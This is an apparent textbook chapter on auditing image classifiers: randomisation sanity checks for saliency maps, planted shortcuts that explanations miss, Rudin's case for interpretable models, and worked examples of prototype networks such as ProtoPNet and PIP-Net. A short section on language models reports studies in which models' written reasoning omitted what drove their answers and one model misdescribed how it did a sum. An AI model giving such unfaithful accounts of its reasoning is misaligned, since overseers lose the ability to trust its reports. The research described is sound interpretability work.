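The 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers. If a map explains the trained network, it should look different after this change. The researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network for recognising objects in photographs, in 17 stages from the output back to the input. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

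Randomising the network's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random. So did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. In the integrated gradients map, a bird remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the values changed almost at once, so pixels that had counted for the class now often counted against it. The bird stayed visible because integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the image, and the product retains the image's shapes even if the gradient is random.

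In a second test the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so it has not learned what distinguishes a zero from other digits. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a map may take it as proof that the network recognised the bird.

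Later work has cast doubt on using the test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one of them determined the label.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identified two flaws in the procedure. First, the usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on how far their values vary together, and those of two pure-noise maps do not. A method that produced random dots would therefore get an excellent score, and gradient maps are known to be noisy. Second, randomising the last layers leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and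 after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of the images with blurred copies and measured how the output changed. By that standard, Guided Backpropagation identified the important regions much better than the gradient did, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to these checks. The first reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before the maps are compared. This only slightly narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel.

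Despite these criticisms, Binder and colleagues also accept the principle behind the 2018 test, that a good map should depend on the weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even a naive method should meet. But noise can pass it, and a faithful map can change less than expected. An auditor can use the test to raise doubts about a method, but a pass is not evidence that a particular map is correct.

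### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A map that depends on the weights may still fail to reveal a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in three sets of images and checked whether explanations exposed them. The images were photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates a child's stage of development. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it appeared only with one class, such as children before puberty.

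The researchers confirmed that each faulty network used its shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the class tied to the shortcut. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class.

Each saliency map was compared with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A similarity score of 1 means that the two images are identical, 0.5 to 0.7 indicates moderate similarity, and two random images score close to zero. The table gives the results for images with a tag.

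| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it, in many cases almost as strongly. For the dogs, the normal network's gradient map matched the ideal tag map better than the faulty network's did. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not tell from the map alone which network had produced the map. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

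An auditor who does not know about the tag may have no images that contain it. For hand X-rays without a tag, the gradient maps of the faulty and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.37. This difference helps little in practice, because an auditor usually has one network and no normal version to compare it with. Even an auditor with both networks could not identify the tag from a difference between their maps of an untagged hand.

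The study also tested TCAV, which uses pictures of a concept supplied by the user, such as a hospital tag, to measure how much a class score depends on that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only for medically relevant concepts, the results for the faulty and normal networks were too similar to reveal the fault. Influence functions also required the researchers to know what to look for. They ranked more tagged training images near the top for a faulty network, but only if the test image itself had a tag.

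Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about shortcuts, people who saw an explanation were more hesitant about the faulty classifiers but did not reject them, giving a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions. After a warning, only the group shown TCAV explanations rejected them, with a median rating of 2.

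*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. However, a person looking at the explanations may not see the information that a statistical score can extract from them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) still described shortcuts, especially complex ones, as difficult to find with standard explanation software.

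Recent research has therefore moved from single saliency maps to whole datasets. An older method, SpRAy, sorts thousands of maps into clusters so that a person can inspect a few typical patterns, such as a corner of the image that is always highlighted. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) calculates which regions of the image are linked, across a dataset, to a sensitive attribute such as the patient's sex. Networks can recognise sex in chest X-rays by signs that people cannot see, and a person inspecting maps one by one would miss them. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), a weakness of pooling maps is that it assumes the shortcut sits in about the same place in every image. The method in the 2026 paper looks for several groups of shortcuts instead, but it also requires the sensitive attributes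 to be known beforehand.

Explanations have a better record in repairing known faults. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several ways of correcting image classifiers that had learned a shortcut from small, heavily skewed datasets. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent one, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters images just enough to change the network's answer and adds them to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the class.

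Most of the other methods needed labels stating which training images contained the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, which worked poorly on complex features and very rare groups. The rare groups matter most here because they include malignant lesions without a ruler, which the faulty classifier gets wrong. The researchers also found it hard to judge which correction had worked best because they had few such images to test on.

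### Language models

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the randomisation tests on text classifiers and found that findings about images do not carry over directly to text. Unlike image classifiers, large language models can write out reasoning before they answer. They generate text one piece at a time, so the written steps can affect the answer, but the steps may omit other things that affected it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues rearranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. Researchers can also trace calculations inside a model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported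 that one of the company's models added two numbers along parallel paths, one for the approximate size and one for the last digit, yet described the method taught in school when asked how it had done the sum. Such tracing can expose a false account, but it covers only selected parts of a calculation and relies on a simplified copy of the model. Hatherley and colleagues call this line of research promising. In 2026, an auditor can use both written reasoning and traced calculations to form suspicions, then test them by changing the prompt or the internal values and observing the answer. The model may still have had a bad reason that neither source reveals.

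### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop using opaque models with explanations attached and instead use models whose reasoning they can follow from the start.

Rudin argues that an explanation matching the model's computation completely would be the model, making the original unnecessary, so every explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. This is convincing for stand-in models, which try to reproduce the network's outputs, but less so for limited statements about the network. "Erasing the ruler changes this answer" can be entirely true without reproducing the network, and a gradient is an exact property of the network, though people may read too much into it. Rudin objects to saliency maps mainly because they leave out too much, as in the husky and flute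 example.

Rudin then argues that imperfect explanations mislead. If a stand-in agrees with the network 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which tenth. Even a stand-in that always agreed with the network might use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that this does not follow, because COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The scores could still be unfair in that case, since other data, such as postcodes, can act as a proxy for race.

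These premises would not be enough if opaque models were much more accurate, because a hospital might reasonably accept a poor explanation in exchange for fewer missed cancers. So Rudin also denies that people generally have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries for each person. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the model, however, helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further, claiming that an accurate interpretable model is almost always available, even in place of a deep network.

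The evidence that interpretable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as criminal records, whereas a single pixel in an image means nothing. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings large gains on images and that interpretability is harder to define for them. The claim for images therefore depends on the measured accuracy of particular designs, such as prototype models. Rudin also accepts that some applications might require an opaque model, but reports never having encountered such an application.

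Hatherley and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Human experts also give reasons that do not match the mental process behind their judgements, and patients rely on those reasons anyway. In one study they cite, teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the radiologists saw saliency maps. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations can increase overconfidence, and suggest countermeasures such as making doctors record their own judgement before seeing the system's.

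The disagreement is partly about what explanations are for. A clinician may benefit from a map that is often roughly right, and the radiologists' results support this. An auditor has to find the cases where the network gives the right answer for a bad reason, and Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that post-hoc explanations reliably reveal these.

Their comparison with human experts also has a limit, which their own example illustrates. A manager cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal, but the real reason is fear for the manager's own position. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change the decision. The same problem arises when a bank customer receives a plausible but unfaithful explanation. If the explanation names low income but the network relied on the postcode, a higher salary will not get the customer a loan.

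A hospital that has not yet chosen a system can follow Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model, if one exists for the task and is accurate enough. An auditor who receives a finished opaque network has to work with that network, treating post-hoc explanations as hypotheses to test by editing its inputs.

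## How a prototype network reaches a decision

A prototype network measures how closely a new image matches each of its stored examples and computes its class scores from those measurements alone. An auditor can therefore treat the examples as part of the decision, unlike the similar training images that a separate program retrieves for an ordinary classifier. The auditor still needs to examine how the network measures a match.

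### Reasoning from earlier cases

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by recalling similar past problems and how they turned out. A mechanic does this when he diagnoses a fault by remembering another car with the same symptoms. The simplest computer version stores every labelled image, finds the one closest to the new image and copies its label.

Comparing images by their raw pixels works poorly. Moving a lesion a few pixels to the left changes a large share of the brightness values, although a doctor would see the same lesion. A neural network can learn a better measure of similarity, because training can place images with the same label close together in latent space. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a classifier on this idea in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*.

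One prototype network for handwritten digits has an encoder that compresses the 784 pixels of an image into 40 numbers, and a decoder that turns 40 numbers back into an image. It also stores 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers. Because a prototype has the same form as an encoded image, the decoder can turn it into a picture, and most of these pictures look like real handwritten digits.

To classify a digit, the network computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each prototype. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these distances. One prototype that looks like a 6 has a weight of −11.12 for the class "6", so an image at a squared distance of 0.1 from it loses about 1.1 points for that class, and an image at a squared distance of 2 loses about 22. The network works largely by elimination, and the class that loses the fewest points tends to win.

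The weights can correct a first impression based on a prototype's picture. Another prototype looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8". Li and colleagues describe it as shared by the three classes and point out that it resembles a 7 with its tail hidden.

The training loss has four terms. One penalises wrong answers and another penalises poor reconstruction by the decoder. The other two keep the prototypes meaningful:

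R₁ = average over prototypes of the squared distance to the nearest encoded training image

R₂ = average over training images of the squared distance to the nearest prototype

A one-dimensional example shows why the network needs both R₁ and R₂. Three training images are at positions 1, 2 and 9, and two prototypes are at 1 and 2. R₁ is zero because each prototype coincides with an image, but R₂ is 49/3, or about 16.3, because no prototype is near the image at 9. Moving the prototypes to 1.5 and 9 raises R₁ to 0.125 but lowers R₂ to about 0.17. When the researchers dropped R₁ in an experiment with pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they dropped R₂, some prototypes resembled one another, and together they did not cover the full range of images.

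The digit classifier was 99.22% accurate on test images, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size. On the car images, where the task was to recognise the angle of view, the prototype network scored 93.5% and the ordinary network 94.2%, a difference of one picture in a test set of 154. These are easy tasks with small, tidy images. The design also depends on the decoder, since users see pictures it generates rather than actual training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when the training data are natural photographs.

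### From whole images to parts

Chen and colleagues replaced whole-image prototypes with parts of images and removed the decoder. They named the design ProtoPNet, for prototypical part network, and demonstrated it on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. A person identifying a bird might point to its head and the bars on its wing, and ProtoPNet similarly compares separate regions of an image with separate prototypes. Training requires a species label for each bird photograph but no labels for heads or wings.

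ProtoPNet first passes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through a backbone such as ResNet-34, with two small layers added at the end. This produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each list is called a latent patch and corresponds roughly to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. ProtoPNet keeps the 49 lists separate, whereas an ordinary classifier would average them.

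A prototype is a list of numbers, the same length as the list for each latent patch. The network compares a prototype with every patch by subtracting the lists number by number, squaring the differences and adding the squares. If a patch were (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and a prototype (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), the squared distance would be 0.01 + 0 + 0.09, or 0.1. With 49 patches per photograph and ten prototypes for each of 200 species, a single photograph requires 98,000 comparisons.

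The network then converts each distance d into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The scores below use ε = 0.0001.

| Squared distance d² | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.22 |

The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. One match at a squared distance of 0.001 counts for about as much as ten matches at a squared distance of 1, so a few very close matches can dominate the result. The score is not a percentage, and a match that scores 6 will not necessarily look twice as close as one that scores 3.

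For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. A bird with its head in a top corner can therefore score as well on a head prototype as one with its head in the centre. A second good match elsewhere does not raise the score. The network also keeps the position of the best match, which a program can display as a box on the new image.

Finally, for each class, the network multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds the products. The softmax function turns the totals into shares, as in an ordinary classifier.

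### A decision worked out by hand

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example small enough to calculate in full. The network tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using four latent patches and five prototypes. The prototypes have names only to help the reader, since training neither uses nor produces names.

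| | Emperor beak | Emperor yellow neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal yellow crests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Patch 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Patch 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Patch 4 (bottom right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | |
| Highest score | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 | |
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | |
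| Points for emperor | 10 | 30 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Points for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 80 | 30 | 115 |

The network returns "royal penguin" by 115 to 47. The 8 in the bottom right patch means that this region lies very close, in latent space, to the prototype labelled "royal beak", so an auditor knows where in the image to look. The row of highest scores lists the best match for each prototype, including the moderate match with the emperor's neck patch, which counts against the decision.

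The model's weights are the same for every image. A match with the crests counts 1.5 times as much as an equally good match with the royal beak, while the black back has a low weight because both species have it. An auditor can look for strange weights before the network classifies any penguins.

A feature's contribution depends on its weight as well as its similarity score. The crests' highest score is only 2, compared with 3 for the neck patch, yet each feature contributes 30 points to its class because the crests have the larger weight. To see what separated the two classes, an auditor can subtract the emperor points from the royal points in each column. The differences are −10, −30, −2, 80 and 30, which add up to the winning margin of 68.

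A reader can also use the table to answer some "what if" questions exactly. If the other four highest scores stayed the same, the decision would change once the score for the royal beak fell below 1.2. Leaving patch 4 out of the comparison would not change the decision, because patch 3 matches the royal beak with a score of 2, and royal would still win by 55 to 47. Covering the bottom right corner of the photograph is a different test, because the backbone might then produce different numbers for the remaining patches too. A score of 8 for the royal beak does not guarantee the answer "royal penguin", because another image could have the same score and stronger emperor features.

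Real score sheets look much the same but are longer. Chen and colleagues show one for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, with three prototypes for the correct species and three for the similar red-cockaded woodpecker.

| Species and prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, first | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied, second | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, third | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
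| Red-cockaded, first | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, second | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, third | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

The first prototype for the red-bellied woodpecker matched the bird's head and the second its wing. The species won with a total of 32.736, against 16.886 for a second species. The three rows shown for the winner add up to 16.929, about half of its total, so an auditor needs the complete sheet to account for the decision.

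On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was between 76.1% and 80.2% accurate, depending on the backbone. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary classifier on the same backbone, and with two older backbones it was more accurate. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. The combined model still adds up points for matches, but it has three times as many prototypes to inspect.

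### Training in three stages

The first stage trains the backbone and the prototypes together. The final weights stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. If a photograph of one species contains a patch close to another species' prototype, the correct class loses points and the loss goes up. The loss to be minimised is:

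loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the other two terms. The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's class, averaged over all training images. The separation cost, Sep, is the same average computed with the prototypes of all other classes, with a minus sign in front.

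In the skin-lesion example, suppose the smallest squared distance between a patch of a malignant image and a malignant prototype is 0.3, and the smallest between a patch and a benign prototype is 1.2. The image contributes 0.3 to the cluster cost and −1.2 to the separation cost. Training can lower the loss by reducing the first distance or increasing the second. It does so by moving the prototypes and by changing the backbone, which moves the patches. Over many images, patches move closer to prototypes of their own class and farther from the rest.

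Both costs depend on the label of the whole image, so neither requires the matching patch to show the lesion. If a ruler appeared only beside malignant lesions, a malignant prototype showing the ruler would keep both costs low. The design therefore does not prevent shortcuts, but anyone who inspects the prototypes may be able to see a shortcut that has become a prototype.

At the end of the first stage, a prototype is a point in latent space that need not correspond exactly to any training image. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the same class. If a prototype is (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and the nearest such patch is (0.8, 0.3, 0.1), the prototype becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0.1). The network then compares new images with the latent representation of a real patch. By contrast, R₁ in the model of Li and colleagues only encourages prototypes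 to lie near training images.

To display a prototype, a program runs its source image through the network and enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the image. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels with the top 5% of scores. The rectangle is a reasonable guide to the prototype's location, but the network compares images using the prototype's list of numbers, which may also reflect pixels outside the rectangle.

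The third stage adjusts the weights of the final layer. The backbone and the prototypes stay fixed, so the similarity scores for a given image do not change, only the points awarded for them. This stage minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the absolute size of every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own. The penalty pushes the weights that started at −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B". The problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Developers can repeat the three stages.

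### When projection leaves the prediction unchanged

Projection moves the prototypes after the network has learned to classify with them, so it could damage the model. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem on when it cannot change a prediction. The theorem covers images that the network classified correctly before projection, and it requires that:

- the patch of the image nearest to each prototype is the same before and after projection;
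- every class has the same number of prototypes, m′;
- the final weights are 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for all others;
- each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from that nearest patch, with the limit depending on a number δ between 0 and 1.

For a prototype of the correct class, the limit is √(1 + δ) − 1 times the distance, and the distance itself may be at most √(1 − δ). For the other prototypes, the limit is the distance times the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ), minus √ε. If all the conditions hold, the score of the correct class falls by at most

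Δ = m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. A lead of at least 2Δ over the runner-up is therefore safe.

With δ = 0.1, a prototype of the correct class may move by up to 4.9% of its distance from the nearest patch. For ten prototypes per class, Δ is 7.37, so the correct class needs a lead of about 14.7 points. The lead in the woodpecker example was 15.85, which suggests that many less clear-cut photographs would not meet this requirement. The bound is also loose, because Δ approaches 6.93 rather than zero as δ approaches zero, even though scores would not change if the prototypes did not move.

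The theorem also assumes that the weights between prototypes and other classes are 0. At the first projection they are still −0.5, so the theorem does not strictly apply to that model. It does explain why moving the prototypes a small distance should do little harm, and the cluster cost helps to keep that distance small. A prediction that does not meet the theorem's conditions may still stay the same after projection. An auditor would learn more about a particular network by running the same test images before and after projection and counting the changed answers.

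### Negative weights

Accounts of ProtoPNet differ on whether a match can count against a class. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models of this type, states that the final weights must be positive. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes the weight between a prototype and a class it does not represent as traditionally negative. In the original paper, these weights start at −0.5 and the penalty pulls them towards zero, but they can stay negative.

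This matters for an audit because there are so many weights for other classes. In the bird model, each species has ten prototypes, and the other 1,990 belong to other species. If each of those 1,990 had a weight of only −0.01 and a similarity score of 1, together they would take 19.9 points off the species' score, more than the woodpecker's lead. Deductions that were the same for every species would cancel out, but unequal ones could decide a close case without appearing on a sheet that lists only matches with a species' own prototypes. An auditor should check the actual weights and ask for the total deduction.

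### What is open to inspection

An auditor can inspect every step from the similarity scores to the class scores. With the similarity scores and the final weights, the auditor can recompute the result using multiplication and addition, see how many points each prototype contributed, and work out how different scores would change the result. The score sheet is a local explanation, and the full set of prototypes and weights is a partial global one.

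Like an ordinary classifier, ProtoPNet ends in a weighted sum. Each input to the sum is a score for how closely a particular training patch matches the most similar region of the image. The auditor can look at both the patch and the region, whereas the inputs in an ordinary classifier are numbers with no labels. A statement such as "the match with this prototype added 80 points" is a faithful explanation of that step, because the network did add those points.

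The backbone remains opaque, and it determines which regions are close together in latent space. An auditor can verify that a patch and a prototype are 0.1 apart, but cannot read from the weights why they are that close. Elhadri and colleagues note that a match does not show whether it rests on shape, colour or texture. The similarity a network computes can also differ from what a person sees. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that ordinary JPEG compression sharply lowered the computed similarity between patches that still looked alike. Later designs that replace the distance with another measure, such as the angle between two lists, still depend on a backbone to produce the lists.

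Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is simple, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third depends on the particular trained model and may be false. Li and colleagues claimed only that their earlier model lets people "partially trace" the path to a classification.

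The explanation "because it has a royal beak" goes beyond what the score sheet shows. The sheet shows that a region of the image resembles a stored patch by the backbone's measure, and a person who looks at the patch supplies the word "beak". If a prototype for the malignant class shows the edge of a lesion with part of a ruler next to it, the sheet gives the exact number of points for the match but not whether the lesion or the ruler produced the match. The auditor can test this by erasing the ruler from the new image and checking whether the similarity score falls.

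## Choosing a prototype model

ProtoPNet gives each class its own prototypes, ties each prototype to one patch of a training image, and adds up the matches to score each class. Later models change one or more of these design choices, which affects what an auditor can learn from the model. Developers also have to decide whether to train a network with prototypes from the start or add them to a network that is already trained.

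### Separate or shared prototypes

A model with ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues note that many of them are redundant because some parts distinguish groups of species rather than single species. ProtoPool, introduced by Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues in 2022, lets all classes share a pool of prototypes. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) ran it with only 205 prototypes for the same 200 species.

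Each class in ProtoPool has a fixed number of slots. Early in training, a slot contains a mixture of prototypes, perhaps 40% of one, 35% of another and smaller shares of the rest. The slot's score is the average of the prototypes' similarity scores, weighted by their shares. Random noise in the mixtures lets the network try out different prototypes, and as training reduces the noise, each slot settles on a single prototype. A penalty makes it less likely that two slots in a class settle on the same prototype.

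ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the whole image from its highest similarity. Suppose a beak prototype scores 5 in one of the 49 cells and 0.1 in the others. The average is 0.2, so the result is 4.8. A prototype of blue sky that scores 5 in every cell gets 0. The subtraction penalises uniform backgrounds, but a branch or a patch of reeds in one corner can still score highly. In Schlinge and colleagues' tests on birds, ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped the background more than ProtoPNet's did. They find this unsurprising, since many species share the same backgrounds.

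A shared pool is much quicker to read through, but a prototype in it no longer belongs to one class. If a lesion classifier used the same "dark border" prototype for malignant and benign lesions, an auditor could not tell from its picture which way a match counted and would have to look up the weights. Correcting that prototype would also affect both classes. Elhadri and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to find the best number of prototypes for a task.

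### A score sheet or a tree of questions

ProtoTree, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert introduced in 2021, replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype. The network finds the image patch closest to that prototype and converts the distance into a similarity, e^(−distance), which is 1 for an exact match. The "present" branch gets a weight equal to this similarity, and the "absent" branch gets the remainder. Each leaf, or end point, stores a probability for every class.

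In a hypothetical tree, the top prototype shows a striped wing and matches the image with a similarity of 0.9. The "present" branch leads to a prototype showing a red crown, which matches with a similarity of 0.8.

| Leaf | Share of the image | Stored share for species A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and crown present | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.684 |
| Stripes present, crown absent | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
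| Stripes absent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.707 for species A. ProtoTree can also follow only the more likely branch at each split, which gives 0.95 here. An auditor should ask which calculation the deployed system uses, because a single path fully explains the 0.95 but only partly explains the 0.707.

A path through a tree with nine levels contains at most nine prototypes, far fewer than a full score sheet. But some steps rest on the absence of a feature, which ProtoPNet's designers wanted to discourage as a form of reasoning. The design also transfers poorly to some tasks. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists an accuracy of 82.2% for ProtoTree on birds, but only 58.9% on dog breeds and 17.5% on flowers. An ordinary network reached 85.3% on the dogs and 95.6% on the flowers. Other researchers had seen the same sharp drop on these datasets, so a mistake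 in one experiment probably doesn't explain it.

### One patch, several pieces or a whole image

A ProtoPNet prototype is a single latent patch, so it cannot represent two features that are some distance apart. Deformable ProtoPNet, by Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2022), builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to each other. If a bird stretches its neck, the pieces for the head and the breast can move apart and still match. The network calculates these shifts from the image, which adds another step that a person cannot follow by reading the weights.

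ProtoViT, by Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), applies a similar idea to vision transformers, networks in which every patch exchanges information with all the others. It matches the pieces of a prototype one at a time, each to a different patch, and restricts later pieces to patches near those already matched. The user then sees several small boxes, which can outline a part more precisely than one large rectangle. But because the patches exchange information, the numbers for one patch are more likely to partly describe another region.

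Whole-image prototypes may suit tasks whose objects have no recurring parts in similar positions. Kim and Ha (2026) argue in *Engram Memory Network* that patch-based explanations become unclear on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, because local patches correspond only weakly from one picture to the next. Their network stores whole training images and updates its description of a new image over several rounds. In each round, it combines the new image with the stored ones, weighted by how well they match. A penalty encourages the network to rely on about three stored images, which it shows to the user.

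Kim and Ha report 88.5% accuracy on a collection of skin lesion images, the highest of the models they compared. When they relaxed the penalty or enlarged the latent space, accuracy rose, to as much as 97.4% on CIFAR-10, but the displayed examples resembled the input less. An auditor also has to guess more with whole images than with patches, because the display does not single out any part of the example.

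### Prototypes with and without a training patch

PIP-Net, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats each position in the backbone's lists of numbers as a prototype instead of storing prototype patches. A ResNet-50 therefore provides 2,048 prototypes. In every cell of the grid, a softmax turns the list into shares, which pushes the cell towards a single prototype. For each class, the network multiplies each prototype's highest share across the grid by a weight and adds the products. No weight can be negative, so a match never counts against a class.

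To make the prototypes meaningful, the network is trained on two altered versions of each image, which differ for instance in colour, and is penalised if corresponding cells go to different prototypes. For each cell, each prototype's share in one version is multiplied by its share in the other, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the sum of these products. With two prototypes, shares of (0.9, 0.1) in one version and (0.8, 0.2) in the other give a penalty of −log(0.74), or 0.30, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 1.71. The network could avoid this penalty by assigning every cell to the same prototype, so a further term penalises prototypes that hardly appear in a batch of images.

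To display a PIP-Net prototype, a program finds the training patches that score highest for it. Seeing several patches can make the feature they share easier to recognise, but none of them defines the prototype. A ProtoPNet prototype, by contrast, comes from a single training patch, so an auditor can look up the patient and the camera behind it.

PIP-Net can report that it does not recognise an image. If no part of the image matches a prototype with a substantial weight, all the class scores stay close to zero. ProtoPNet's softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the known classes, even for a photograph of a chair. With PIP-Net, the builder still has to choose how low the scores must be for the system to abstain, and abstention does not protect against shortcuts. If a photograph of an unfamiliar skin condition includes a ruler, it could match a ruler prototype well enough to get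 a diagnosis.

In 2025, Schlinge and colleagues knew of no model that had separate prototypes for each class and, like PIP-Net, stored no patches. OPAL, the network by Carretero and colleagues, now does both. It reserves five positions in the list for each class and has no trainable weights after them. Its published formula measures the distance to a fixed direction for each class, which amounts to choosing the class whose five highest shares have the largest sum. An auditor can check this by adding five numbers per class. OPAL also trains in a single stage, without projection. However, it cannot share prototypes between classes, and every class has the same number of them, however varied it is.

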